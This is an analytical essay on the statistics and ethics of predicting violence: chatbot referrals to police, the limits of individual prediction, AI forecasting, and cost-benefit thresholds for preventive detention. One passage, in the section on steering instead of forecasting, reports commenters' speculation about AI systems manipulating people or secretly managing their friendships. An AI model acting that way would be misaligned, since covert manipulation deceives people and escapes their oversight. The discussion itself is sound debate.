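The asymmetry has limits. Someone who spends 54 days in custody has a lawyer, and newspapers can report his case. A company also has a commercial reason for restraint, because users may stop confiding in a chatbot if they think it might call the police. OpenAI says it weighs privacy in these decisions. The old threshold may have been too high, so the pressure to lower it doesn't prove that the new one is too low. But the public will be just as angry after the next missed attacker, wherever the threshold is, because some attackers will fall below any threshold that leaves most users alone.

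### What a lower threshold does to precision

In a hypothetical example, a company's chatbot has 100 million users, and 100 of them will carry out a serious attack within a year. Forty of these attackers write nothing about their attacks. The company considers three rules for reporting people to the police.

| Rule for a report | People reported | Future attackers among them | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
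| User states a target, a means and a time | 200 | 20 | 10% |
| Reviewers see a credible risk without those details | 2,000 | 40 | 2% |
| User writes repeatedly about violence | 50,000 | 60 | 0.12% |

Each loosening of the rule finds 20 more attackers. The first also reports 1,780 more innocent people, or 89 for each extra attacker, and the second reports another 47,980, or about 2,400 for each. After the next attack by someone who had written about violence, critics could truthfully say that the loosest rule would have caught him. They would be less likely to mention the 49,940 innocent people it would have reported that year, although that is only about 1 in 2,000 of the chatbot's users.

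The loosest rule could even prevent fewer attacks than the second rule. Suppose the police have time to look carefully at 2,000 reports, and a careful look stops half of the attackers. Under the second rule, they stop 20 attacks. If the loosest rule produces 50,000 reports and officers can spend only a few minutes on each, they might stop a quarter of the 60 attackers, or 15 attacks. Governments that require companies to report more people would also have to pay for more officers to read the reports.

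Attackers may also adapt. Once people know which statements lead to a police visit, those with a serious plan have a reason not to mention it in the chat, just as spies have a reason to train for the polygraph. People who are angry, lonely or writing a crime novel have less reason to be careful. If more of the 60 attackers kept their plans out of the chat, precision under every rule would drop further.

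### The case for referring people anyway

A referral doesn't have to lead to an arrest. Police can read a report, check their records and decide to do nothing, and even a short visit is a far smaller burden than detention. In this respect, chatbot companies are better placed than the examiners in the polygraph study. Police can find out whether someone owns a gun, has attacked anyone before or has a family who are afraid of him, although they can't test whether he will become violent.

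In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI had the chats and the police knew about the mental health visits and the guns, but neither had all the information. Suppose, again for illustration, that 1 in 1,000 people who write as this user did will go on to attack someone. Suppose also that, among people who write this way, future attackers are 30 times as likely as the rest to have a record of police removing guns. Someone who writes this way and has such a record would then have about a 3 per cent chance of attacking. Most such people would still never hurt anyone, but an officer deciding which homes to visit again would have good reason to start with theirs.

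Some misses are also avoidable without the benefit of hindsight. Before the shooting, several of the company's own employees noticed the danger and wanted to call the police. Their view was reasonable given what they had read, and O'Leary has said that the company would now act on it.

Even so, the outcome alone doesn't show whether managers made a mistake. The public knows about this account because its owner killed people. OpenAI's reviewers saw it among other accounts whose owners had also written about violence, and a rule that would have flagged this user would have flagged everyone who looked equally dangerous. If there were 5 such people that summer, the company should almost certainly have reported them all, but with 5,000 the decision would be much harder, and Canadian police would have needed a way to decide whom to visit first.

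## How far individual behaviour can be predicted at all

A police officer choosing among thousands of worrying chatbot users wants to know which of them will kill. Whether a more intelligent forecaster could tell her depends partly on whether the future killers already differ from the others. If the events that will determine who kills haven't happened yet, there may be no difference to detect.

Suppose that on 1 January, 20 of the example city's 100 future murderers for the year already have a firm plan. The other 80 will kill during quarrels that haven't started, and nothing yet distinguishes them from 7,920 other inhabitants with similar tempers and lives. The best possible forecaster could give the 20 planners a probability close to 100 per cent, but each of the other 8,000 people only 1 per cent. The city could detain the planners without detaining anyone innocent, but 80 murders would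 still happen. To prevent those as well, it would have to detain all 8,000 people, including 7,920 who would not have killed anyone.

A calibrated forecaster flags few innocent people only when its probabilities are close to 100 per cent. A superintelligent forecaster could therefore help a great deal in a city where many harmful acts are planned, but much less where many arise from quarrels, which are harder to foresee. The evidence on how much of a person's future can be predicted comes mostly from attempts to predict more ordinary things, such as school grades, job losses and births.

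### Error that better data would remove

A forecast can go wrong because the forecaster lacked information or used it badly. It can also go wrong by chance. Yan and Rahal (2025), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, start from a simple sum:

actual outcome = best possible prediction + chance

The best possible prediction would apply the correct formula to perfect measurements of every relevant fact. A real program may use the wrong formula. Its facts may be missing or too coarse, as when a police record uses the word "assault" for both a shove and a stabbing. The outcomes used to train it may also be wrong, as when arrest records missed half of the violent Baxstrom patients. Researchers call these errors *reducible*, or epistemic, because better data or better models would remove them. The error that remains in even the best possible prediction is called *irreducible*, or aleatoric,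 uncertainty.

The best possible prediction of a yes-or-no act such as murder is a probability. That probability is close to 0 or 100 per cent for everybody only if chance plays almost no part in whether a person commits the act.

How much of a forecast's error is irreducible depends on when the forecast is made and what the forecaster can measure. Before a fair coin is tossed, nobody can predict the result with better than 50 per cent accuracy. Once it is in the air, a forecaster with a fast camera that measures its speed and spin might predict how it will land, but a spectator still can't.

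### The Fragile Families Challenge

Much of the recent debate began with the Fragile Families Challenge, a 2017 competition whose results Salganik and colleagues published in 2020. It used a survey of more than 4,200 families with a child born in a large American city around 2000, many to unmarried mothers. Interviewers had spoken to the families when the child was born and at ages 1, 3, 5, 9 and 15. Competitors received almost 13,000 variables from the years up to age nine and had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's grades, whether the household had suffered material hardship and whether the main carer had lost a job.

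The organisers scored the entries by R² on families whose outcomes the competitors hadn't seen. R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than giving everyone the average. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) reports that the best of 160 submissions scored 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for grades and 0.03 for lay-offs. The winners did only modestly better than a linear regression with four variables chosen by an expert on such families.

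For calibrated forecasts of a yes-or-no outcome, R² equals the average probability given to people who experienced the outcome minus the average given to people who didn't. If the lay-off forecasts were calibrated, carers who lost their jobs had received probabilities only about three percentage points higher, on average, than carers who kept theirs.

However, R² doesn't show how many people a forecaster can identify with confidence. Suppose one forecaster names 20 of the city's 100 murderers with certainty and knows nothing about the other 80. A second forecaster narrows the search for all 100 to a group of 500 people and gives each of them a 20 per cent chance of being a murderer. Both have an R² of about 0.2. The city could act on the first forecast without detaining anyone innocent, but acting on the second would detain 400 innocent people. A low R² for ordinary outcomes therefore doesn't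 rule out a few confident and correct predictions of murder.

Lundberg and colleagues later interviewed 40 of the families to find out why some predictions had failed, concentrating on teenagers whose grades the models had predicted poorly. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, some errors came from coarse or mistaken survey answers, and others from facts the survey didn't cover. One girl did better at school than predicted because she had strong support from people outside her immediate family, which a longer questionnaire could have captured. But no questionnaire at age nine could have recorded the later events that changed some teenagers' grades.

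### Predicting births with a whole country's records

The Fragile Families competitors had data on few families and had to predict outcomes six years ahead. *Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition with much better conditions. Its 147 participants predicted which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have or adopt a child between 2021 and 2023, using data up to the end of 2020. They first used a long-running survey that covers health, relationships, values and plans for children. A smaller group then used government registers of income, work, education, housing and family ties for the whole population.

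| | Government registers | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| People with known outcomes | About 5.9 million | 1,382 |
| Share who had a child | 15% | 22% |
| Sensitivity of the best model | 64% | 66% |
| False positive rate | 9% | 2% |
| Precision | 55% | 91% |
| F1 score | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Simulated ceiling for F1 | 0.88 to 0.96 | 0.86 to 0.94 |

The F1 score is an average of precision and sensitivity that is low whenever either is low. The survey's higher base rate inflates its score somewhat. When Sivak and colleagues reduced that rate to 15 per cent, the score fell to 0.63, still slightly above the registers' 0.59.

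These models are good by the standards of violence prediction. The best survey model was more than 30 times as likely to flag a future parent as to flag anyone else. This likelihood ratio was about 7 for the best register model and, in Pollanen's analysis of Florida defendants, 4.3 for a "high risk" rating from COMPAS. Even with a likelihood ratio of 30, only about 1 in 330 flags for murder in the example city would be correct.

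Much of the survey's advantage came from asking people whether and when they intended to have children. A model that used only those answers had an F1 score of 0.64, and just 38 per cent of the submitted survey models beat it. Someone forecasting murder can't count on a comparable question, because people have much more reason to lie to a researcher about wanting to kill than about wanting a baby. Chatbot conversations may sometimes reveal an intention to kill, as they perhaps did before the Tumbler Ridge shooting, but many people write about violence without intending any.

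Even a sincere intention isn't a reliable forecast. Of 337 partnered women who said in a survey that they didn't expect another child, 12 had one within three years.

The best register model hardly improved when trained on more than about 100,000 people, although the registers had data on about four million. Averaging the predictions of several models didn't help either. About 21 per cent of the people in the register test who had a child were missed by all five of the best models.

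### How much of the error is biology

Births are unusual because medical researchers have measured some of the chance involved. A couple who try to conceive may succeed in the first month or the thirtieth, and a pregnancy may end in a miscarriage. Sivak and colleagues used those measurements to estimate how well anyone could have predicted the births.

They built an artificial population from the ages, partners and intentions of 1,231 women in the survey. Every simulated woman who has a partner and wants a child starts trying at once and continues for three years. Each month, a random draw determines whether she conceives, with a probability that depends on her age and a randomly assigned level of fertility. Another draw determines whether the pregnancy leads to a birth. Women without a partner have no children, and neither do women who don't want a child, apart from a few whose contraception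 fails.

The researchers then trained a model on this population, giving it each woman's age, whether she had a partner and what she intended. Only these factors and chance affect births in the simulation, so all the model's remaining errors are due to chance. When contraceptive failure caused 1 per cent of births, the model's F1 score was 0.94 for a population like the survey's and 0.96 for one like the registers'. When it caused 17 per cent, the estimated share of unplanned births in the Netherlands, the scores fell to 0.86 and 0.88.

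The real survey model had an F1 score of 0.76. The simulated chance therefore accounts for between a quarter and a little over half of its shortfall from a perfect score, but this is approximate because an F1 shortfall can't be divided exactly between causes. For the registers, this kind of chance accounts for less than a third.

The true ceiling could be higher than the simulated one, because some of what the simulation treats as luck may depend on genes or illnesses that a doctor could detect. It could also be lower, because the simulation leaves out separations, job losses and changes of mind. Sivak and colleagues think they have probably underestimated chance overall. That is plausible, but a forecaster with better information might foresee some separations, so some of what they left out may be predictable too.

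Whether an attack becomes a murder also depends on chance events during and after it. Whether a stabbing kills the victim may depend on exactly where the knife lands and how quickly an ambulance arrives, so a forecaster who foresaw the stabbing perfectly still couldn't be sure of the death. Forecasters might therefore predict serious attacks better than murders, and a government that wants to prevent either might reasonably ask them to predict attacks.

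### Nearly 500 other outcomes

Births and grades might be unusually hard to predict. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) therefore went back to the Fragile Families survey and tried to predict 484 outcomes at age 15. For each outcome they trained up to 15,160 models on data collected between birth and age nine. They chose the best model on one part of the data and scored it on another, because a model that scores well by luck would otherwise appear better than it is.

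The median R² was 0.03. For 31 per cent of the outcomes, the chosen model did no better than giving everyone the average.

Cantrell and colleagues also compared each chosen model with a regression that used a single, automatically selected fact. The median gain from the additional machine learning was 0.01, and the regression did better for 31 per cent of the outcomes. The table gives results for height, one of the most predictable outcomes, and for several outcomes related to violence or rule-breaking.

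| Outcome at age 15 | R², chosen model | R², one fact |
|---|---|---|
| Height, as the teenager reported it | 0.61 | 0.31 |
| Suspension or expulsion from school | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Rule-breaking, as the carer rated it | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Threatening people, as the carer rated it | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Serious physical fights, as the teenager reported them | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Delinquency, as the teenager reported it | 0.05 | 0.00 |
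| Ever stopped by the police | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The machine-learning model predicted height much better than a regression that used only the child's sex. But the regression nearly matched the model when the researchers added one more fact, the child's height relative to other children at age nine.

Combined measures were easier to predict than single answers, with a median R² of 0.06 compared with 0.02. A rating of general hardship averages over hunger, unpaid bills and evictions, so the chance events behind each of them partly cancel out. Predicting one murder involves no such averaging, so a forecaster may be able to judge a man's general tendency to violence quite well and still be unable to say whether he will kill someone this year.

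These results don't measure how well a court or a superintelligent forecaster could predict violence next month. The forecasts span six years of childhood and adolescence, when people change quickly. The researchers used only half of their sample, 2,121 families, and applied the same automated procedure to every outcome. For five outcomes, the procedure did about as well as the winners of the original challenge, so the automation probably didn't reduce accuracy much. Teenagers may also misreport their fights, and no model can predict those errors.

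The test was easier than real use in one respect. The models were trained on data from children of the same age, in the same years, as the children whose outcomes they had to predict. An authority has to train its model on past data and apply it to people living in changed conditions.

### Chance or missing information

Yan and Rahal argue that an outcome is hard to predict only relative to a particular set of information, so the poor performance of current models doesn't show that it is unpredictable. Future researchers may have much more information. Yan and Rahal mention epigenetic data, which record chemical changes that affect how genes work and which scientists have only recently become able to measure. They also argue that we can't tell how close present forecasts are to the best accuracy possible, because nobody can observe that limit.

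Freiesleben and Zezulka set out what a researcher must show before inferring from a prediction competition that lives are inherently unpredictable. The models must come close to the best prediction that the available facts allow, which requires enough data and a wide enough variety of methods. The researcher must also show that the low scores weren't due to unmeasured facts or a poorly defined outcome. The Fragile Families Challenge used varied methods, but it had three times as many variables as families. Interviewers also found relevant facts that the survey had left out.

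The families were also poorer than average, and the outcomes concerned adolescents, whose lives are less settled than those of older adults. Freiesleben and Zezulka cite a study of people in their forties in which models predicted hourly wages with an R² of 0.53. They conclude that predictions from the data usually available are very likely to be poor, especially for young and marginalised people, but that the challenge doesn't establish a permanent limit.

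The Dutch competition answers part of this criticism. It had data on millions of people, and several very different methods reached similar scores, so a small sample or a bad algorithm is unlikely to explain the registers' low score. Missing facts are still a good explanation, because the registers contained nothing about intentions and the organisers withheld medical records for privacy.

Yan and Rahal are right that a low score can't prove that an outcome is unpredictable. But their argument is no reason to expect that the missing information would be enough to predict it. A government that detains people today also has to rely on the forecasts it has, and can't justify holding someone on the grounds that better data might one day support the decision.

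Some of the information a forecaster needs may also not exist yet. Yan and Rahal point out that it is easier to predict how someone will vote in the next election than in the third election from now, because the person may move house, marry or lose a job before then. The delay wouldn't matter if a forecaster could work out all those events from the present state of the world. In 1814, the physicist Laplace imagined such a forecaster, an intellect that knew the position of everything and all the forces acting on it, and could therefore predict the future with certainty.

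### Why chaos might limit even a superintelligence

Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that even a superintelligence with unlimited memory and computing power could not do what Laplace imagined if it had to obey the laws of physics.

Their argument starts from measurement. Every instrument has limited precision, so the forecaster always begins with some small error about the present. In many systems this hardly matters, because the error stays small. In a *chaotic* system it grows exponentially. If it doubles every day, it will be about a thousand times as large after 10 days and a million times as large after 20. Eventually the error is so large that the forecast is useless. In general:

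time until the forecast fails = doubling time × log₂ (largest tolerable error / initial error)

The length of a reliable forecast grows only with the logarithm of measurement precision, so better measurement extends it very little. If errors double every day, measurements a million times as precise would add only about 20 days. Precision also can't improve forever, because quantum mechanics limits how exactly anyone can know both the position and the momentum of a particle. After a certain time, no amount of intelligence can improve the forecast. Heninger and Johnson give the example of weather simulations, which are more accurate than historical averages for about 10 days and less accurate after that.

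Single nerve cells, small networks of them and nerve cells in sense organs can all behave chaotically. Heninger and Johnson think chaos in the brain probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour inherently unpredictable.

This last step is the weakest, as they partly acknowledge. The same cells can also behave without chaos, and it is not known whether tiny uncertainties in them grow enough to affect what a person does. The molecules in a kettle move chaotically, but the water still boils a few minutes after someone switches the kettle on. A person's habits may be just as insensitive to what individual cells do.

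Firm plans may be especially insensitive to small accidents because the planner can correct for them. If a man is determined to attack someone and finds the gun shop closed, he can come back the next day or go to another shop. But a man who kills in a quarrel might never have done so if he had left the bar five minutes earlier. If this is right, chaos protects the privacy of the city's 80 quarrellers much better than that of its 20 planners.

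Chaos also leaves some things predictable. In January, a forecaster in London can't say whether it will rain on 10 July, but can say that July will probably be warmer. Similarly, a forecaster might know that a man has a 20 per cent chance of attacking someone this year without being able to predict any more precisely whether he will. Heninger and Johnson point out that even such averages can shift unpredictably in more complicated chaotic systems, so this limited predictability isn't guaranteed.

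The argument is also about long forecasts. In *Predictability of Complex Systems*, a review of work in several sciences, Xu, Bi and colleagues (2025) likewise describe chaos as allowing short-term prediction but ruling out long-term prediction. They suggest working out how far ahead forecasts remain accurate enough for the user. If farmers need forecasts that are right 80 per cent of the time, and weather forecasts fall below that after 10 days, a monthly forecast is no use to them. Nobody has established the corresponding period for violence. It may be minutes for a bar fight and months for a planned attack, and forecasting only when an act is near could avoid much of the problem.

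### Steering instead of forecasting

Several readers of Heninger and Johnson's essay replied that an intelligent agent doesn't need to forecast everything. People can't predict the weather a month ahead, so they build houses that withstand many kinds of weather. An expert pinball player can't predict where the ball will be in a minute, but can keep it where the flippers can control it. One reader added that chaotic systems are unusually easy to steer, because a small push at the right moment can have a large effect later.

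Other readers disputed how far this goes. The agent has to keep measuring and pushing, because its influence fades once it loses contact. Other people are also exerting influence, and they may react faster than the agent. One commenter thought that unpredictability would protect nobody, because people are easy to manipulate and many humans are already good at it. Another replied that if an AI needed constant contact to control someone, a retreat in the countryside might break its influence.

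The steering reply is strong when the aim is to prevent violence. An AI that could calm a quarrel or persuade a man to store his gun elsewhere wouldn't need to know whether violence would have followed. But it wouldn't have identified the future murderers, and it couldn't justify detaining anyone. To prevent all 80 unplanned murders in the city, it might have to interfere in the lives of all 8,000 people who seemed equally likely to commit one. Talking to people burdens them much less than imprisoning them, though they might reasonably object to a machine that secretly managed their friendships.

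Acting on a forecast makes it harder to check. If a city predicts that someone will be violent, intervenes, and no violence follows, it can't tell whether the intervention worked or the forecast was wrong. A psychiatrist who admits a suicidal patient to hospital has the same problem if the patient survives.

One critic of the essay agreed that chaos matters for forecasting "a very specific human's exact thoughts and behaviors hours and days into the future", but thought nobody should expect such forecasts anyway. The critic argued that AI could far surpass people without them, and gave the example of a system that could do the work of ten trillion capable people at a hundred times human speed. Preventive detention doesn't require predicting a person's exact thoughts, but it often requires a forecast of their behaviour months or years ahead.

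### What AI forecasters can do now

An AI system has won one of the seasonal Metaculus Cups, online tournaments in which entrants give probabilities for public events such as elections and economic figures. Luck affects who wins a single season, but a system that forecast badly would be unlikely to beat experienced human forecasters.

Tests on particular people have been less impressive. In the Dutch competition, one team trained a language model on written life histories made from people's register entries. Another team used the same kind of neural network to process each life as a sequence of events. Both had an F1 score of 0.57. The winning method, a well-established one that combines many decision trees, scored 0.59.

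Language models have improved a great deal since that round ended in October 2024, so these scores may understate what current models could do. Cantrell and colleagues also left the newest methods out of their study of 484 outcomes, and say it is an open question how well those methods would perform. But when such different methods get nearly the same result from the same records, the main obstacle is probably information missing from the records, such as intentions nobody wrote down, which a better language model couldn't read.

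Success at forecasting public events is good evidence that an AI can weigh scattered reports and turn them into sensible probabilities, which would help someone assessing a threat. It is much weaker evidence that the AI could identify a future murderer, partly because forecasting tournaments reward entrants for doing better than their rivals. A forecaster can win by saying 70 per cent when its rivals say 55, but a city that detained everyone with a 70 per cent chance of killing would expect that three in ten of them would not have killed anyone.

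Forecasters also have more evidence about public events. Thousands of people write about an election before it happens, pollsters ask voters how they intend to vote, and earlier elections provide a guide. A man planning a murder may tell nobody, and he can change his plans if he learns of the forecast.

Many public questions concern totals, in which chance variation between individuals cancels out. If the example city averages 100 murders a year and they occur independently, a forecaster who predicts between 80 and 120 will be right in about 19 years out of 20, without knowing who the murderers will be.

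Tournament questions also provide little evidence about forecasts of very small probabilities. To find out whether people given a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing do so at that rate, and not at 1 in 1,000, researchers would have to follow thousands of them. Even forecasters with no skill can do well on the usual scores. A common one, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between the forecast and what happened, so lower is better. A forecaster who gave every inhabitant of the city the same 0.01 per cent chance of killing would get an almost perfect score of about 0.0001.

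An AI that is good at public forecasting might be most useful for giving honest, modest probabilities. If it estimated that a worrying chatbot user had a 3 per cent chance of attacking someone, an officer would still have to decide what action that chance would justify.

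## How probable a harm must be before restraint is justified

A 3 per cent chance that a chatbot user will attack someone may be enough to justify a police visit, but few people would jail him for a year on that basis. The *threshold probability* of a measure is the probability of harm above which the measure is justified. A government can set it with a simple formula that compares the harm the measure would prevent with the harm it would cause. Some legal scholars reject that comparison for measures as severe as detention, partly because it could justify detaining almost any number of innocent people to prevent a sufficiently terrible harm.

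### Deriving the threshold

Suppose a man will commit a harmful act with probability *p* if the authorities do not restrain him. Let *H* be the size of the harm and *e* the chance that restraining him prevents it. Let *B* be the burden of restraint on a person who would not have committed the act. *H* and *B* must be in the same unit, such as money, years of life or days in jail.

If the man would have acted, restraining him prevents *eH* of harm on average. If he would not have acted, restraining him costs *B* and achieves nothing. Restraint therefore does more good than harm, on average, when

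*p* × *eH* > (1 − *p*) × *B*

Solving for *p* gives the threshold:

*p* > *B* / (*B* + *eH*)

This formula leaves out the burden on people who would have committed the harm. That may seem fair, since a man who was about to stab someone can hardly complain that the police stopped him. But when the police detain him he hasn't stabbed anyone, and he may lose a year of his life. If the government counts the burden on everyone it restrains, the cost is *B* in every case and the threshold is higher:

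*p* > *B* / (*eH*)

*Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (Bulgakov and Turchin, 2026) gives a formula for the money a hospital saves by acting on predictions of events such as cardiac arrest. The formula implies the same threshold, but for the average precision of all the hospital's alarms. An average can meet the threshold even when it includes people who should not be restrained. Suppose the threshold is 10 per cent and a city detains 100 people who each have a 50 per cent chance of attacking someone and 100 who each have a 2 per cent chance. The average is 26 per cent, so the programme passes, although half of the detainees are far below the threshold. The city should apply the threshold to each person's probability.

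### Three sizes of harm

The table gives the threshold when restraint always works, so that *e* is 1.

| Size of the harm | Counting the burden on innocent people only | Counting the burden on everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the burden | 1 in 11 | 1 in 10 |
| A tenth of the burden | 10 in 11 | No probability is high enough |
| A million times the burden | 1 in 1,000,001 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

If a harm is ten times as bad as the burden of restraint, a government that counts only the burden on innocent people should restrain anyone whose probability of causing it is above 1 in 11. If everyone it restrains is just above that threshold, about ten in eleven of them would never have harmed anybody.

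The middle row corresponds to a maxim of the eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone, who thought it "better that ten guilty persons escape, than that one innocent suffer". If this means that one wrongful conviction is as bad as ten wrongful acquittals, a court should convict only when the probability of guilt is above 10 in 11, or about 91 per cent. Meyerson (2009), in *Risks, Rights, Statistics and Compulsory Measures*, reports that the evidence scholar Alex Stein derives a threshold of 0.9 from the maxim, and 0.999 for someone who would let a thousand guilty people go free rather than convict one innocent person. When C. M. A. McCauliff surveyed American federal judges in 1982, they put proof beyond reasonable doubt at about 90 per cent on average. That is close to the threshold implied by Blackstone's ratio, though the judges were interpreting a legal standard and may never have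 weighed wrongful convictions against wrongful acquittals.

Blackstone's ratio compares how bad wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals are, not how many of each a court makes. Suppose a court convicts only when the probability of guilt is above 10 in 11. If it convicts 1,000 defendants who each have a 95 per cent chance of being guilty and acquits 100 who each have a 50 per cent chance, it will convict about 50 innocent people and free about 50 guilty ones.

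Pollanen's usual benchmark for risk tools is a precision of 50 per cent, which lawyers call the preponderance of the evidence. Pollanen offers it only as an analogy, because the law on pretrial detention sets no figure. In the formula, a threshold of 50 per cent means failing to prevent the harm is exactly as bad as restraining an innocent person.

If the harm is a million times as bad as the burden, even the unflagged inhabitants of the example city are above the threshold, because each has about a 1 in 990,000 chance of committing murder this year. The city would restrain all 1,000,000 inhabitants, of whom 999,900 would not have killed anyone. That may be reasonable if the burden is as small as walking through an airport metal detector. But the ratio is the same when the burden is a year in prison and the harm is a million times worse, as a world-scale catastrophe might be. Many people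 who accept the metal detector would refuse to imprison a million people to prevent one such event, and the formula doesn't account for the difference.

A pure cost-benefit rule therefore requires less precision as the harm gets worse. The worst harms also tend to be the rarest, so a government that follows the rule will accept the most false positives for the acts that are hardest to predict.

Doubts about whether restraint works raise the threshold. If the harm is ten times the burden but detention prevents it only half the time, the threshold rises from 1 in 11 to 1 in 6. Above the threshold, detention is better than doing nothing, but a milder measure may be better still. Suppose a man has a 20 per cent chance of committing a harm ten times as bad as the burden of detaining him, *B*. If detention always prevents the harm, it prevents 2*B* of harm on average and imposes a burden of *B*,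 for a net benefit of *B*. If supervision at home is a tenth as burdensome and prevents 60 per cent of such harms, it prevents 1.2*B* and imposes a burden of 0.1*B*. Its net benefit is 1.1*B*, so the government should supervise him instead.

### How bad a month in jail is

In *United States v. Salerno* (1987), the US Supreme Court allowed courts to detain defendants before trial when the government's interest in safety outweighs the individual's interest in liberty, but it did not say how much risk is enough. Stevenson and Mayson (2022) tried to measure both interests in *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*, using an online survey about time in jail and being the victim of a crime.

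Stevenson describes the questions in an episode of UVA Law's podcast *Common Law* (S4 Ep 7). Respondents first listed what would be hard about each experience. They then chose between, for example, spending a month in jail and being the victim of a burglary. If someone preferred the month in jail, the next question involved a longer stay. After a few such choices, respondents said how much time in jail would be exactly as bad as the crime. The researchers asked them to imagine both the jail time and the crime happening to themselves, because people might care less about an imaginary detainee they assumed had done something wrong.

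The median respondent thought a burglary was as bad as one day in jail, a robbery as bad as three days, and a serious assault as bad as a month. Nearly a third of the sample said they or a loved one had been in jail or prison, and about another third said they or a loved one had been the victim of a crime. The medians in both groups were almost the same as in the whole sample. Stevenson and Mayson summarise the study in *Virtually No One is Dangerous Enough to Justify Jail*, published in The Appeal.

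By these values, jailing people for a total of one month is worthwhile only if it prevents at least one serious assault, ten robberies or thirty burglaries. The figures for robbery and burglary assume that a month in jail is thirty times as bad as a day, which may be too high. Someone can lose a job after a few days in jail, and a longer stay doesn't repeat that loss.

Suppose a month in jail does as much harm as a serious assault, and five people each have a 20 per cent chance of committing such an assault in the next month. Jailing all five for the month prevents one assault on average but does five times as much harm as it prevents. Detention would break even only if the whole 20 per cent chance fell within the next six days and the court released everyone afterwards. A threshold therefore has to specify a period as well as a probability. According to a summary, *Pretrial Detention and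 the Value of Liberty* says that no known statute or court has done so.

Existing tools fall far short of these thresholds. Stevenson and Mayson report that in studies of one widely used tool, only 2.5 per cent of defendants in the highest risk group were rearrested for a violent offence within a month. A court would have to jail forty of them for a month to prevent one such offence. Police don't hear about every assault, but even if the true figure were 10 per cent, the detentions would do ten times as much harm as they prevented.

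A court that jails defendants with a 2.5 per cent risk and believes this does more good than harm must value their suffering at no more than a fortieth of what the median respondent did. Stevenson and Mayson suspect that courts do give defendants' suffering less weight, perhaps because they see defendants as criminals who have given up their right to liberty, or because so many defendants are poor and black or brown.

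The survey uses median values, but a cost-benefit calculation should use averages, which can be much higher. If three people think that an assault is as bad as two weeks, one month and one year in jail, the median is one month but the average is four and a half months. Using that average, a month's detention would require a risk of about 22 per cent, so the group with a 20 per cent risk would almost qualify. Inquest's *Choosing Freedom* adds that people may not imagine jail or an assault accurately, and that the survey leaves out harm to families and neighbours.

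Stevenson and Mayson wrote the Inquest article with Bambauer and Roth, who had independently developed much the same method. Bambauer and Roth (2021) used it to judge whether prison sentences are proportionate to the harm crimes cause, and they too found a strong aversion to prison. But women in their survey were more willing than men to be physically attacked rather than go to prison, whereas Stevenson and Mayson found little difference between the sexes. The broad result therefore seems more reliable than any particular exchange rate.

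Stevenson and Mayson left out murder, rape and domestic violence. Most people would accept a lifetime in jail to avoid being murdered, so a researcher learns little by asking how long they would stay. Extending the results to murder requires an assumption, for example that a murder takes fifty years of the victim's life and a year in jail is as bad as losing a year of life. If the city counts the burden on everyone it detains, it can then detain a person for a year only if his risk of killing someone is above 2 per cent. The flagged inhabitants of the example city have a risk of just under 1 per cent, so the city should leave them free. But if grief and fear double the harm of a murder, the threshold falls to 1 per cent. Locking up all 10,098 people on the list would then prevent almost as much harm as it caused, although 9,999 of them would not have killed anyone. Anyone who finds that unacceptable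 needs an argument against cost-benefit rules themselves.

### Weighing wrongful release against wrongful detention

Several legal scholars have defended weighing the mistake of releasing a dangerous man against the mistake of confining a harmless one. Meyerson quotes Alexander Brooks, who thought the first mistake was worse and supported American laws that confine some sex offenders after they have served their sentences. David Boerner compared such laws to triage, in which doctors with too few resources try to minimise total suffering. David Woods argued that the state may shift risk from potential victims to the people likely to harm them.

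In the earlier example of 10,000 people with a 20 per cent risk each, detaining everyone would wrongly confine about 8,000 people, while releasing everyone would wrongly free about 2,000. Even if only the burden on innocent people counts, detention is better only if a wrongful release is more than four times as bad as a wrongful detention, so it isn't enough for Brooks to show that a wrongful release is worse. A murder is probably more than four times as bad as a month in jail, but a broken nose probably isn't.

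These scholars are right that the victims count. Neither the 8,000 harmless people who would be detained nor the people the other 2,000 would attack deserve to be harmed, and a government has to choose between the two groups even if it refuses to compare them.

### Whether a harmless detainee is a mistake

Someone could also defend the detention by denying that the government made any mistake about the 8,000. It said they were dangerous, and each of them did have a 20 per cent chance of attacking someone. Similarly, a drunk driver who gets home without hitting anybody was still dangerous.

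Whether this is right depends partly on where the 20 per cent comes from. Meyerson argues that in a group with a 75 per cent rate of reoffending, three quarters of the members certainly will reoffend and the rest certainly won't, so the probability reflects only our ignorance of who is who. If the same is true of the 10,000, then 2,000 of them were future attackers from the start, and the government mistook the other 8,000 for attackers. Any of those 8,000 could complain that a better investigation would have cleared him. But if the attacks will arise from quarrels that haven't started yet, all 10,000 people may be alike on the day the government detains them, in which case it hasn't mistaken one kind of person for another.

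Even in that case, 8,000 people lose their freedom and their detention prevents nothing. Describing their risk correctly doesn't lighten that burden. The average inhabitant of the example city also carries a risk, of 1 in 10,000, and nobody would detain him for it. Calling the 8,000 dangerous therefore justifies detaining them only if a 20 per cent risk is high enough to warrant detention.

The comparison with the drunk driver also leaves out his choice to drink and drive, which the law can punish. A man may be in the 20 per cent group because he is young, grew up with violent parents and has few friends, none of which is an offence.

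### Meyerson's case for a much higher standard

Criminal courts also imprison some innocent people, because they convict without being certain of guilt. The legal scholars Alan Dershowitz and Christopher Slobogin have suggested that people who accept this have little reason to object to false positives in preventive detention. Meyerson replies, using an example from Charles Nesson, that the evidence used to convict people differs from the evidence used to predict what they will do.

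A guard and 25 identically dressed prisoners are in a yard. A distant witness sees one prisoner hide in a shed while the other 24 kill the guard, but can't tell which prisoner hid. Each prisoner has a 96 per cent chance of being guilty, which is above Blackstone's threshold, yet Meyerson thinks it would be wrong to convict any of them on this evidence. She would accept a conviction if the 96 per cent came from an eyewitness who recognised the defendant and proof that he had a motive. That evidence is connected with what this particular man did, and he can challenge it. It also covers more of the relevant facts, so one new discovery is less likely to overturn it.

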